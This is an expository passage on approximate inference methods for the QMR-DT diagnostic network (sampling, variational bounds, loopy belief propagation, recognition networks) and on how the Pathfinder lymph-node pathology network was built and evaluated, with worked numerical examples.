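In the 1990s, exact methods could not handle most of the difficult conference cases, so researchers tried several ways of approximating the posterior probabilities. If an approximate algorithm gives a patient a 48 percent chance of a disease, the doctor can't tell from the number whether the network implies 48 percent or 5 percent.

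### Likelihood weighting

The original QMR-DT program used a form of random simulation called likelihood weighting, which repeats a simple trial thousands of times. In each trial, the program draws a set of diseases at random. In the basic version, it makes each disease present with its prior probability. It then scores the set by how probable the patient's findings would be in someone with exactly those diseases. The estimate for a disease is its share of the total score:

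posterior ≈ (total score of the trials in which the disease is present) / (total score of all trials)

Take the patient with two positive findings from the Quickscore example. Disease A has a prior of 1 percent and link strengths of 0.80 and 0.50. Disease B has a prior of 10 percent and a link strength of 0.20 to each finding, and both leaks are 0.01. If a trial draws B but not A, each finding has a probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or 0.208, so the trial scores 0.208 × 0.208, or about 0.043. A run of 100 trials might look like this:

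| Diseases drawn | Score per trial | Trials | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0001 | 89 | 0.009 |
| A only | 0.405 | 1 | 0.405 |
| B only | 0.043 | 10 | 0.433 |
| Both | 0.508 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **0.847** |

The estimate for A is 0.405/0.847, or 48 percent, which is close to the exact answer of 49 percent only by luck, because it depends on a single trial. If the program had drawn A alone twice, the estimate would have been 65 percent. In about 37 percent of such runs, A never turns up and its estimate is zero. About 13 percent of the time, two runs would both miss A and give the same wrong estimate.

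In this example, 10,000 trials would be enough to draw A about 100 times. Sampling is much harder in QMR-DT because the right set may contain several rare diseases. Two diseases that each have a prior of one in 1,000 are drawn together in only one trial in a million.

### Drawing the likely diseases more often

A program can save trials by drawing promising diseases more often than their priors suggest, then correcting the scores. This is importance sampling. Suppose it makes A and B each present in half of the trials. The combination "A only" now turns up in 25 percent of trials instead of 0.9 percent, so the program multiplies its score by 0.009/0.25, or 0.036. In general:

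score = P(findings | diseases drawn) × (probability of drawing this set from the priors) / (probability of drawing it under the new rule)

With enough trials, any rule for drawing diseases gives the right answer as long as every disease the patient could have has some chance of being drawn, though a poor rule needs more trials. Ideally, the program would draw each disease with its posterior probability, but that is the number the program has to compute.

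Self-importance sampling gets around this by using the program's own estimates so far. Shwe and Cooper (1990, reissued 2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation*, describe how this worked in QMR-DT. A quick calculation first proposed about 25 likely diseases. The program drew an average of one of these per trial, and gave every other disease a chance of at least one in 1,000. As the run went on, it updated these chances:

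new chance of drawing a disease = (original chance + g × current estimate) / (1 + g)

In the main tests, g was the number of trials divided by 10,000. If a disease started with a chance of 0.001 and had an estimated posterior of 0.40 after 10,000 trials, its chance would move to about 0.20. Keeping the original chance in the formula stops an early estimate that is too high from dominating the sampling. An early estimate that is too low is harder to correct, because the program keeps drawing the disease rarely and collects little evidence that could raise the estimate.

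### Did two runs agree?

In the 1991 evaluation, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues ran 40,000 trials for each of 23 teaching cases, which took an average of 94 minutes per case on a Macintosh. They had no exact posteriors to compare against, so they ran every case twice with different random numbers and compared the two runs' probabilities for the ten diseases ranked highest in the first run.

The two runs had a correlation of 0.93 over all the cases. The correlation was at least 0.90 in 20 of the 23 cases, but only 0.61 in case 22, a patient with a heart attack. The program did not estimate its own error, so a doctor who ran that case once would have had no sign that a second run would give noticeably different probabilities.

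Middleton and colleagues took the close agreement as evidence that the estimates had converged, while noting that agreement is "necessary but insufficient" to prove it. Correlation is also a fairly lenient measure of agreement. It would still be 1 if the second run had halved every probability, although their plot shows that most of the pairs were close to equal. A disease that both runs missed would not count.

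On many of the harder conference cases, the two runs did not agree well. The team addressed this with Markov blanket scoring, which gets more information from each trial. If a run of 100 trials on the two-finding patient never draws A but draws B ten times, the basic method estimates A at zero. In every trial, Markov blanket scoring calculates the probability of A given the findings and the other diseases drawn, which is about 98 percent when B is absent and 11 percent when B is present. The program adds that fraction of the trial's score to A's total, which gives an estimate of 12 percent. This is still much lower than the exact answer of 49 percent, but A is no longer missing from the list.

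Shwe and Cooper tested the improved program on two conference cases with 51 and 50 positive findings. They ran each case for 64 hours to get a reference answer, then compared it with 16-hour runs of the full program and of versions that each lacked one part. The table gives the correlations for the 20 diseases that the reference run ranked highest.

| Version | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
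| Full program | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Without the initial list of likely diseases | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Without Markov blanket scoring | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Without self-importance sampling | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The 64-hour runs used the same algorithm as the full program, so they could share its errors, and Shwe and Cooper say they can't be certain the reference answers are right. The second row is reassuring, though, because those runs started from different diseases and still reached similar answers, which is better evidence than repeating a run from the same starting point.

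They also found that a few trials with probabilities far above the rest may be a sign that the program has not sampled enough. The probabilities can vary so much that one trial outweighs all the earlier ones. In the first case, the probability of having no diseases and all of the patient's findings was about 10^−130, while for the best sets of diseases it was about 10^−44. The run without self-importance sampling had two outliers, at about 10^−57, and had missed sets of diseases that were ten trillion times more probable.

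A program could easily show this warning to its user. But a run without outliers can still be wrong, because a program that never finds a good set of diseases won't produce any outliers.

More trials can't correct an error in the network itself. The patient in the first case had secondary pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs caused by another disease. The 64-hour run gave this diagnosis a probability of 0.00066 and gave 0.99 to the primary form, which is not caused by another disease. Shwe and Cooper attribute this mainly to a missing arrow from mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve that the patient also had. A doctor who saw only the output could not tell whether the error came from the simulation or the network.

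The success on two cases did not extend to the rest. Jaakkola and Jordan later wrote their own version of the improved program, including Markov blanket scoring, and ran it twice on all 48 of their conference cases, with 400,000 trials each time. Many of the estimates from the two runs were far apart.

### Replacing findings with bounds

Jaakkola and Jordan's own method, which they call variational, simplifies the network until an exact method can handle it, instead of using random trials. Positive findings make the exact calculation slow, so the method replaces the probability of some of them with a simpler expression that is never lower than the true probability and has a separate factor for each disease.

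To see how this works, give each link of strength q a weight, θ = −ln(1 − q), and do the same for the leak. Add up the weights of the leak and of the diseases that are present, and call the total x. The noisy-OR then becomes P(finding positive) = 1 − e^(−x), and Jaakkola and Jordan use the bound

1 − e^(−x) ≤ e^(ξx − f*(ξ)), where f*(ξ) = (ξ + 1) ln(ξ + 1) − ξ ln ξ

Here ξ is a positive number that the program can adjust. Because x is a sum over diseases, e^(ξx) is a product with one factor for each disease. A replaced finding is therefore as easy to process as a negative one. It only multiplies the odds of each disease (the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent) by (1 − q)^(−ξ). The program chooses the values of ξ that give the tightest bound on the probability of all the findings together.

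The approximation can go wrong when the patient has only the first finding, to which diseases A and B have link strengths of 0.80 and 0.20. The best ξ is close to 2. Setting ξ to 2 multiplies the odds of A by 1/0.20², or 25, which gives a posterior of 20 percent, compared with an exact answer of 21 percent. It multiplies the odds of B by only 1/0.80², or about 1.6, which gives 15 percent, compared with an exact answer of 57 percent. The approximation therefore ranks A above B, although B is more probable. It also weakens explaining away. If another test proves that the patient has B, and the program adjusts ξ again, the probability of A falls to about 14 percent instead of 4 percent.

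This is an unfair test, because the method is meant for findings with many possible causes, whose effects tend to average out. The program also avoids using the bound for findings where it works badly. It first replaces every finding, then measures how much restoring each one improves the overall bound. It restores the findings that make the most difference, typically 8 to 16, and processes those exactly with Quickscore.

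Four of the conference cases had few enough positive findings for an exact comparison. With eight findings processed exactly and the rest approximated, the method took 0.11 seconds on average, compared with 27 seconds for the full exact calculation. A doctor would have had to read the top 23 diseases on the approximate list to find all 20 that the exact calculation ranked highest. When Jaakkola and Jordan used only the eight exact findings and ignored the others, the doctor would have had to read more than 50. The approximated findings therefore improve the ranking a lot, even though the method treats them crudely.

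The other 44 cases had no exact answers, so Jaakkola and Jordan first used their bounds to check the random simulation. They also derived a lower bound on the probability of all the findings together, which the simulation estimates too. Any estimate outside the two bounds must be wrong, and in many cases the estimate was far outside them. In 24 of the 48 cases, both long runs gave estimates roughly within the bounds and also agreed closely with each other about the diseases.

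They used those 24 answers as the reference. The variational method needed 0.29 seconds per case, and a doctor would have had to read its top 30 diseases to find the 20 most probable. When the simulation ran for 8.8 seconds per case, she would have had to read its top 70.

This is a strong result for the 24 cases, but we can infer little from it about the other half, where the simulation failed the check and there was nothing reliable to compare with. The variational method may well do worst on those patients too.

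The variational method can warn its user, because the bounds also give a range for each disease's posterior. Let L₁ and U₁ be the lower and upper bounds on the probability of the findings together with the disease, and L₀ and U₀ the bounds on the probability of the findings without it. Then:

L₁ / (L₁ + U₀) ≤ posterior ≤ U₁ / (U₁ + L₀)

A doctor could rely on a narrow range to reflect correctly what the network implies. Across the 48 cases, about a third of the ranges were narrow, but nearly half were so wide that they ruled out nothing. Jaakkola and Jordan attribute this mainly to Quickscore's rounding errors, which became serious when it had to process 16 positive findings.

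A range too wide to be useful is still a helpful warning that the method can't confirm the estimate, although the estimate may be correct. A third of the ranges are tight, but this may be less useful than it sounds, because the count includes every disease in the network, and most diseases are very unlikely in any one patient.

### When the answers flip back and forth

Loopy belief propagation is another fast method that doesn't use random trials. Each node sends its neighbours a message, which is a set of numbers that summarises the evidence from the rest of the network. The nodes keep updating their messages until the numbers stop changing. In a network without loops, this gives the exact posteriors.

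QMR-DT has many loops. Two diseases that share two findings form a loop, because a message can go from the first disease to one finding, on to the second disease, and back through the other finding. Evidence can therefore return to where it started and be counted again as if it were new.

This often does surprisingly little harm. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999, reissued 2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, tested the method on ALARM, a network for monitoring intensive-care patients, and on two kinds of artificial network. The messages always settled, after an average of 9 to 15 rounds, and the resulting probabilities were close to the exact ones.

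Murphy and colleagues tested the method on QMR-DT using the four conference cases with exact answers, and the messages did not settle in any of them. The probabilities of nearly all the diseases alternated between two quite different values, and the correct posterior was not always between them.

To find out why, they first made the priors very small in an artificial network of the same two-layer type, and it began to flip as well. Then they gave the diseases in QMR-DT random priors between 0 and 1, and all four cases settled on good answers. Random priors aren't a practical solution, because the average disease would then affect half of all patients, but the result shows that QMR-DT's size and loops alone don't explain the failure. Small link strengths could also cause flipping.

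One possible explanation is that a real patient has far more positive findings than a network with such low probabilities would normally produce. Murphy and colleagues tested this by giving one of the other networks similarly atypical findings, but its messages still settled. The paper leaves the exact cause open. A plausible explanation is that when all the diseases start out improbable, each possible cause of a finding gets full credit for it in the same round, then loses that credit in the next because the others now look probable.

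Flipping is at least a clear warning, and a user can see it after only a few rounds. In all of the experiments with the ordinary method, the answers were good whenever the messages settled.

Attempts to stop the flipping made this warning less reliable. Averaging the two values gave very poor estimates. Murphy and colleagues also tried mixing each new message with the previous one, which they called momentum. Three of the four QMR-DT cases then settled, but on probabilities that were badly wrong for several diseases. A doctor would have seen stable numbers, with nothing to show that they were wrong.

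### Could a better algorithm guarantee a good answer?

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which limits what any approximate method can guarantee. Huggins (2013) explains the result in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. It applies whether the answer must be within a fixed distance of the true probability, such as 10 percentage points, or within a fixed percentage of it, such as 10 percent.

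A textbook chapter, *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, adds that the first kind is NP-hard for any permitted error below 0.5. A program that always answers "50 percent" is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points, and the theorem implies that we are unlikely ever to have a fast method that guarantees a smaller error on every network. According to Huggins, random simulation probably can't avoid the problem either, since a fast method that succeeded with high probability would contradict what most complexity theorists believe.

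The proof relies on networks with extreme probabilities, which can represent difficult logic puzzles. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby therefore looked at networks without such probabilities. They compared the highest and lowest probabilities that a node's table gives for each of the node's states. Huggins explains that if the ratio between the two is never too large, a fast randomised algorithm can guarantee an answer within a chosen factor of the truth.

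QMR-DT has the kind of extreme probabilities that the positive result excludes. The blood culture for tularaemia has a leak probability of about one in 17 million, while the weakest link strength in the network is 0.025, so the ratio for that finding is more than 400,000. The theorem doesn't show, however, that QMR-DT is impossible to approximate.

Some algorithms can calculate in advance a limit on how long a reliable answer will take, such as the one Chavez and Cooper describe in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (1990). The user chooses the acceptable error, and the algorithm analyses the network to calculate the limit. It then meets the chosen error with high probability. With likelihood weighting in QMR-DT, the user chose the running time with no guarantee that it would be long enough.

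Calculating how many trials are needed can itself be hard. For simulations based on a standard theorem about counting how often an event occurs, Dagum and Chavez (1993) show in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that it is NP-hard even to determine whether the number is finite. No finite number is enough if the true probability is zero, and finding out whether it is zero can be as hard as the original problem. Very small probabilities also require many trials. To estimate a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10 percent, a program that only counts occurrences needs around 100 of them, and therefore about ten million trials.

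### Neural networks that learn to diagnose

A recognition network is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that learns from examples. The builder uses the diagnostic network to generate millions of artificial patients with known diseases, then trains the neural network to predict the diseases from the findings. This training takes most of the computing, so each real patient requires only one quick calculation.

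In *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN2O Networks*, Morris (2001, reissued 2013) tried recognition networks on an artificial network with more than 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. He built it to resemble QMR-DT, which was not publicly available. He trained a simple recognition network on ten million artificial patients, then used another ten million to train a larger version with an additional layer.

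He tested both on eight sets of 1,000 artificial patients with five diseases each, and compared them with Jaakkola and Jordan's method and with a form of importance sampling. The recognition networks did very well on all but one of the sets. However, they had an advantage because their training included information about which findings doctors tend to report, which the other methods lacked.

Morris argues that this information matters a great deal. From the published figures for QMR-DT, he estimates that a fully examined patient would have at most a few hundred positive findings and at least ten times as many negative ones. Yet the test cases list similar numbers of each. Doctors evidently report a much larger share of the positive findings, so an unmentioned finding is more likely to be negative than QMR-DT assumes.

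Ignoring unmentioned findings can cause large errors. Suppose that doctors report half of all positive findings and almost none of the negative ones. If a disease has a link strength of 0.80 to a finding that nobody has mentioned, and the leak is 0.01, the odds of the disease should fall by about 40 percent. Ten such findings should reduce the odds by a factor of about 160, but QMR-DT leaves them unchanged. Quickscore's "exact" answers also ignore unmentioned findings, so an approximate algorithm can match them perfectly and still give the wrong odds for the patient.

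Treating every unmentioned finding as negative would be worse. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) reports a test of this using a noisy-OR model and artificial disease and symptom profiles. With all symptoms reported, the model was right every time. When only 20 percent were reported and the model counted the rest as absent, its accuracy fell to 36 percent. A version that left unreported symptoms out of the calculation reached 63 percent, and one that modelled how symptoms come to be reported reached 73 percent. The profiles did not come from real patients, and the model had learned its link strengths from the same data, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the percentages.

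Users get less warning of errors from recognition networks than from the other methods, because there are no repeated runs to compare and no messages that fail to settle. The network gives a probability for every disease, even if the patient is unlike any in its training data. Morris's version also ignored negative findings, so entering "no fever" would not have changed the answer. If a specialist corrected a link strength in the diagnostic network, someone would have to generate new patients and retrain the neural network before the correction had any effect.

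Morris's scoring method suggests a useful check. The joint probability of the findings and one complete set of diseases is easy to calculate exactly, even in QMR-DT, because it only involves multiplication. A doctor could therefore compare the network's probability for the program's diagnosis with its probability for her own. If hers were a thousand times more probable, she would know that the approximate method had missed something. If the program's diagnosis were more probable, there could still be a better one that neither had considered.

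Dedieu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a recognition network that answers in a single pass can't produce explaining away, so it picks every cause that fits the findings. Morris, however, argues that a large enough network that also used negative findings could in principle learn the exact posteriors, which already take explaining away into account. His experiments don't settle the question because he didn't compare individual posteriors with exact ones.

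Dedieu and colleagues prefer a form of message passing that looks for the single most probable set of causes. They rewrote the messages so that the computation for each finding grows in proportion to its number of causes instead of doubling with each added cause. In their experiments, the method was faster than variational methods and often learned better noisy-OR models, but they did not test it on diagnosis with QMR-DT. They ran it for 100 rounds and averaged each new message with the previous one, much like the momentum that hid the flipping in QMR-DT. A medical program using this method would need to check whether the messages had really settled.

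Researchers outside medicine still train neural networks on simulated cases. *PRIM* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to identify the root cause of a fault. The transformer learns from artificial systems and then scores each possible cause directly. The paper cites theory showing that the true posterior settles on the right cause as data accumulate, but a user cannot tell from this whether the transformer's answer is accurate in a particular case.

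Other builders avoid approximation by simplifying the model. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a dialogue system that takes a patient's history, uses the noisy-OR but assumes that one disease is mainly responsible for the patient's condition. This lets it calculate its posteriors exactly, and a reviewer could confirm them with a second program. But if a patient has two diseases that together explain her symptoms, the system will still divide all the probability among single diseases, and nothing in the calculation will show that the assumption is wrong.

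## What did Pathfinder show about building and checking a network by hand?

When QMR-DT gives a strange posterior, the error may come from the stored numbers or from the approximate calculation. Pathfinder calculates posteriors exactly, so approximation can't cause such errors. An expert also supplied its probabilities directly, rather than having them converted from older ratings. Its builders recorded how long the work took, compared two versions on the same patients, and looked for the causes of the largest differences.

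### One node for all the diseases

Pathfinder helps pathologists diagnose disease from sections of lymph node under a microscope. Mononucleosis, a benign infection, can resemble Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. If a pathologist mistakes the cancer for the infection, the patient misses treatment that could save their life. The opposite mistake exposes the patient to unnecessary chemotherapy. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases up to 65 percent of the time.

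The program covers 25 benign diseases, 9 types of Hodgkin's disease, 18 other lymphomas and 10 cancers that have spread from elsewhere. Its findings, which the papers call features, include more than 100 that a pathologist can see under the microscope. A feature can have more than two values. For example, necrosis (dead tissue) can be absent, present or prominent.

All the diseases are values of a single node, so the model assumes that the patient has exactly one of them. This assumption limits the computation needed for exact inference, and it is reasonable here because two diseases rarely occupy the same part of the same lymph node.

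*Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes a consultation with Pathfinder. The user reports that follicles (round clusters of immune cells) fill more than 90 percent of the section, lie back to back and have prominent polarity. Pathfinder suggests looking for monocytoid cells. The user reports that these cells are prominent, and only the early phase of AIDS remains on the list of possible diagnoses.

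To choose its suggestion, the program estimates how much each unreported feature would improve the diagnosis, on average, and subtracts the cost of looking for it. It evaluates features one at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together.

The other diseases in this consultation have a posterior probability of zero, which can happen only if the expert said that some reported feature never occurs in them. If the expert was wrong about that, the network rules out the disease no matter what else is observed, just as QMR-DT's zero prior rules out primary aldosteronism in men.

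### Same numbers, different answers

Bharat Nathwani, a specialist in lymph-node pathology, supplied the medical knowledge. The team first planned to copy INTERNIST-1's scoring, so he gave an evoking strength and a frequency, each from 0 to 1, for each pair of disease and feature. He repeatedly insisted that his frequencies were much more reliable than his evoking strengths. The team eventually discarded the evoking strengths and calculated replacements from the frequencies and priors.

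They also had to agree on what the features meant. One specialist called Sternberg-Reed cells, abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five in four square centimetres of tissue. Another allowed up to ten. A reviewer can't check the probability of "rare" cells without knowing which definition applies. Four specialists worked out common definitions, and Nathwani made the decision when they could not agree.

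The method of combining probabilities matters a great deal, even when the definitions and the probabilities themselves are agreed. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988, reissued 2013), Heckerman applied three methods to the same probabilities in 24 cases. Nathwani rated the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them.

Simple Bayes, which assumes features are independent given the disease, scored 8.52. A second method, which also assumes independence given the absence of the disease, scored 7.33. A third method, loosely based on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, scored 0.03.

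The third method probably failed partly because it ignored evidence against a disease. Suppose one feature gives a disease a score of 60 percent, and a second feature never occurs in that disease. Bayes' rule reduces the disease's probability to zero, but the third method leaves the score at 60 percent (before it rescales the scores to add up to 100). A specialist who read every stored number would have had no reason to prefer one method to another.

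In five of the 24 cases, Nathwani preferred the second method to simple Bayes. Heckerman suggests that both methods counted related features more than once, but that the second method's extra false assumption weakened the effect. A reviewer who corrected only that assumption would have made the results worse in those cases.

Heckerman removed two of the study's original 26 cases because Nathwani found their lists of features confusing. In the same two cases, simple Bayes and the second method gave every disease a probability of zero. This happens when each disease has at least one reported feature that the expert said never occurs in it. The user can at least tell from such a result that there is a problem with either the report or the expert's zero probabilities.

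### Drawing the network in pieces

Simple Bayes worked well, but it falsely assumed that features are independent of each other once the disease is known. In some diseases, for example, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the channels between them have been partly or completely destroyed. In 1986 Heckerman and Nathwani tried and failed to add arrows between such features.

Heckerman would ask Nathwani whether, given any disease, seeing one feature changed the chance of seeing another. Nathwani sometimes replied that he had never thought about the two together. He used one feature to distinguish the diseases in one group and the other for those in a different group, and he never confused the two groups.

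Heckerman's solution was the similarity network, in which the expert considers only pairs of diseases that doctors are likely to confuse. His book illustrates the method with five causes of severe sore throat in patients aged 5 to 18. The expert first links similar diseases, so that a chain of links connects every disease to every other. For each linked pair, the expert then draws a small network as if those two diseases were the only possibilities.

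The small network for strep throat and viral pharyngitis (a viral sore throat) has arrows from the number of tonsils involved to pus on the tonsils, and from fever and abdominal pain to a "toxic", or very ill, appearance. It has no arrow from the disease to fever, because the expert thinks temperature alone does not help to separate the two diseases. The small network for tonsillar cellulitis and peritonsillar abscess, two deeper infections around the tonsils, includes the quality of the patient's voice and has no arrows between findings.

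A program then combines the small networks into the full network, which contains every node and arrow that appears in at least one of them. Voice quality is therefore in the full network even though it does not appear in the comparison of strep throat with viral pharyngitis.

Five diseases form ten possible pairs, but four pairs are enough to link them all. Pathfinder covered 62 diseases, so an expert could work through as few as 61 of the 1,891 possible pairs. Heckerman and Nathwani used this method to build Pathfinder's network in about 35 hours.

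The method also helps with two of the hardest parts of an audit, finding omissions and checking claims of independence. According to Heckerman, comparing two similar diseases helped Nathwani avoid leaving out relevant features. If one small network implies that two findings are independent in patients with strep throat and another implies that they are not, a simple algorithm can detect the contradiction.

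The full network also contains claims the expert never considered directly. If two features never appear in the same small network, the full network makes them independent given the disease. Heckerman proved that such claims follow from the ones the expert did make. But he accepts that experts may assume independence where a large dataset would refute it, and the full network will then reproduce the mistake.

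The proof assumes, among other things, that no combination of findings completely rules out a disease. Pathfinder violates this condition whenever it assigns a probability of zero. Heckerman says this was the only condition that made the method less useful for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, and he hoped that further theoretical work would relax it.

### How many numbers did the expert supply?

The two versions have different names in different papers. In Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, Pathfinder 1 is the version with independent features and Pathfinder 2 is the one with arrows between them. (Heckerman's book calls them Pathfinder III and IV.)

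The new arrows greatly increased the number of probabilities the network needed. A feature that also depends on necrosis, which has three values, may need three sets of probabilities for each disease instead of one.

Heckerman reduced this work with partitions. A partition divides the diseases into groups in which a feature is equally common, so the expert gives one set of probabilities per group. If the sore-throat expert thinks a muffled voice is equally common in every disease except peritonsillar abscess, he gives two probabilities instead of five, and the program copies one of them to the other four diseases.

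| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining diseases and features | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Building the similarity network | None | 35 hours |
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities derived through partitions | None | 61,118 |
| Probabilities from the expert | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Assessing the probabilities | 40 hours | 39 hours |
| **Total time reported** | **about 48 hours** | **about 85 hours** |

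Pathfinder 2 has more than four times as many probabilities as Pathfinder 1, but Nathwani had to supply fewer of them. This is an achievement, since critics had long argued that a probability model of this size was impractical.

The table also implies that Nathwani supplied one probability about every ten seconds. Heckerman's memoir describes a more careful method, in which the expert imagines a wheel with a shaded region. The expert decides whether the event is more or less likely than the wheel stopping in that region, then adjusts the region until the two seem equally likely. Nathwani could hardly have done this 13,736 times in 39 hours. However, the recorded time may not cover all his work, because Heckerman also credits him with four months on building and evaluating the model.

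Another specialist would need 229 hours to review the probabilities that Nathwani supplied, at one minute each. She could check many of them only against her own judgement. Some are around one in a million, and Heckerman and colleagues say that measuring the probabilities by experiment would take too much time and money.

She would also have to review the partitions. On average, the program derives more than four probabilities for each one the expert supplied, so a single mistake can affect several diseases. But if she corrects a shared number, the program can correct all its copies.

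### Fifty-three difficult cases

Heckerman and Nathwani tested both versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. They took the cases in sequence, including those with badly stained or badly cut sections, and left one out only if its slides were missing or the tissue was not from a lymph node. This was a fairer selection than INTERNIST-1's, which excluded more than half of its cases because the program did not cover the diseases.

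Doyen Nguyen, a pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani, examined the slides and entered the features. She used only what she could see under the microscope, without expensive tests. When she was unsure what a feature looked like, she could consult a library of more than 4,000 images.

Nathwani then saw her list of features and the probabilities from each version, in random order and without labels. He rated from 0 to 10 how accurately each set of probabilities reflected his beliefs. Pathfinder 1 averaged 7.99 and Pathfinder 2 averaged 8.94. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

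The random order makes this a reasonable comparison of the two versions, but Nathwani, who rated them, had also supplied the probabilities in both. A high rating means that the program combined his numbers in a way he agreed with. If he was wrong about how often a feature occurs in a disease, he would probably have approved a posterior with the same error. A second specialist could have rated the same 53 cases in far less time than it took to build the network.

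### What would the errors cost a patient?

It is hard to tell from a one-point difference whether the extra work on Pathfinder 2 was worthwhile, so Heckerman and Nathwani estimated how much harm each version's errors would do. They measured the harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

They first needed a value for every combination of true disease and diagnosis. Nathwani imagined himself as the patient. For serious mistakes, he stated the risk of immediate, painless death he would accept in exchange for a certain cure. For minor ones, he stated how much he would pay to avoid them. He valued a micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, at $20, so if he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, that mistake counted as five micromorts. Setting these values took about 60 hours.

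They then compared the diagnosis that followed from each version's probabilities with the one that followed from Nathwani's own probabilities for the same features:

inferential loss = expected value of the diagnosis from Nathwani's probabilities − expected value of the diagnosis from Pathfinder's probabilities

Both expected values use Nathwani's probabilities. In an invented case, he thinks a patient has a 10 percent chance of Hodgkin's disease and a 90 percent chance of mononucleosis. Missing Hodgkin's disease carries a loss of 100,000 micromorts, and treating mononucleosis as Hodgkin's disease carries a loss of 20,000. The expected loss is 10,000 micromorts for a diagnosis of mononucleosis and 18,000 for a diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease, so he chooses mononucleosis.

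A wrong probability produces a loss only if it changes the diagnosis. If Pathfinder gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 15 percent, the diagnosis stays the same and the loss is zero. If it gives 20 percent, Hodgkin's disease becomes the better choice and the loss is 8,000 micromorts.

| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis as from Nathwani's probabilities | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
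| Mean loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
| Standard deviation | 1,684 | 104 |

At $20 per micromort, Pathfinder 2 is worth about $6,000 more per patient. Heckerman and Nathwani calculated that it would repay its 40 extra hours of work, at a combined rate of $400 an hour, after three patients. Nathwani had valued a micromort at $10 in the 1988 study. At that value, the work would be repaid after about five patients, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact value.

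This result depends on very few cases. Pathfinder 1 had a loss in only six, and the mean and standard deviation of its losses imply that one patient accounted for at least 45 percent of the total. The significance level for the difference in losses was 0.08, much weaker evidence than the ratings gave.

Heckerman and Nathwani also conclude that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as its expert, because its loss was small and not significantly different from his. But his loss was zero in every case by definition, so the study could not have shown that he was wrong, and a test on 53 cases could easily miss a real difference. A safer conclusion is that Pathfinder 2 nearly always led to the diagnosis he would have chosen from the same list of features.

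The evaluators had good reasons for not using the patient's true disease as the standard. Nguyen's list might omit or misdescribe a feature, and no program could be expected to make up for that. In a separate study that did use the true disease, a non-specialist's errors in recognising features completely hid the difference between the versions. For a patient, what the pathologist notices may matter more than which version of the program she uses.

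### Looking for the causes

In the most informative part of the evaluation, Heckerman and Nathwani audited every case in which the two ratings differed by more than 1.5 points. Pathfinder 2 did better in 12 of these cases and Pathfinder 1 in 3. In some cases, the difference had more than one cause.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| **Pathfinder 2 did better** | |
| Asking about a feature in combination with another gave better probabilities | 5 |
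| Partitions gave better probabilities | 4 |
| The patient had features that depended on each other | 3 |
| The expert had learned more since Pathfinder 1 | 2 |
| Pathfinder 2 divided a disease into subtypes | 1 |
| Probabilities were better for unknown reasons | 2 |
| **Pathfinder 1 did better** | |
| An edit had left a set of probabilities missing | 1 |
| Probabilities were worse for unknown reasons | 2 |

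The new arrows most often helped by improving Nathwani's estimates. For Pathfinder 1, he had to estimate directly how often the large lymphoid cells in each disease have cytoplasm of a given colour. For Pathfinder 2, he first estimated how often each type of large cell occurs, then how often each type has that colour. If 30 percent of patients have a type that is pale 90 percent of the time, and the rest have a type that is pale 20 percent of the time, the overall figure is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 41 percent. An expert finds the separate figures easier to judge than their average.

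Nobody could have found the error in the case with subtypes by checking individual probabilities. Necrotizing lymphadenitis has two forms. Kikuchi's form may lack necrosis but never has large numbers of plasma cells, a type of immune cell. The other form always has necrosis and sometimes has many plasma cells. A patient with many plasma cells and no necrosis therefore can't have either form.

Suppose the two forms are equally common, 40 percent of patients with Kikuchi's form lack necrosis, and 30 percent of those with the other form have many plasma cells. A program that treats them as one disease has accurate overall figures of 20 and 15 percent, but it multiplies them and gives a 3 percent probability to the impossible combination of many plasma cells and no necrosis. Dividing the disease in two reduces that probability to zero.

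Another error came from Nathwani's own knowledge. For Pathfinder 1, he had said clusters of epithelioid histiocytes, another kind of immune cell, never occur in most of the diseases. During an earlier evaluation, he saw small numbers of them where he had expected none. He watched for them in his daily work over the next year and gave better probabilities for Pathfinder 2. Evidence from real patients revealed this error, which a test of the network's agreement with his beliefs could not have done.

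An expert who revises a network by hand can easily forget to add probabilities that the change requires. Heckerman and Nathwani give an example from Pathfinder 2, where karyorrhexis, the break-up of cell nuclei, depends on necrosis. Necrosis is always present in cat scratch disease, so the expert doesn't need to say how often karyorrhexis occurs in that disease without necrosis. If he later decides that necrosis is occasionally absent, he has to supply those probabilities.

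The software left this check to the user. Heckerman and Nathwani were careful but still made several such errors during late revisions, and one affected a test case. A program could find these gaps by listing every combination of values that has become possible but has no probabilities. Like finding QMR-DT's zero prior, this search would need no medical knowledge.

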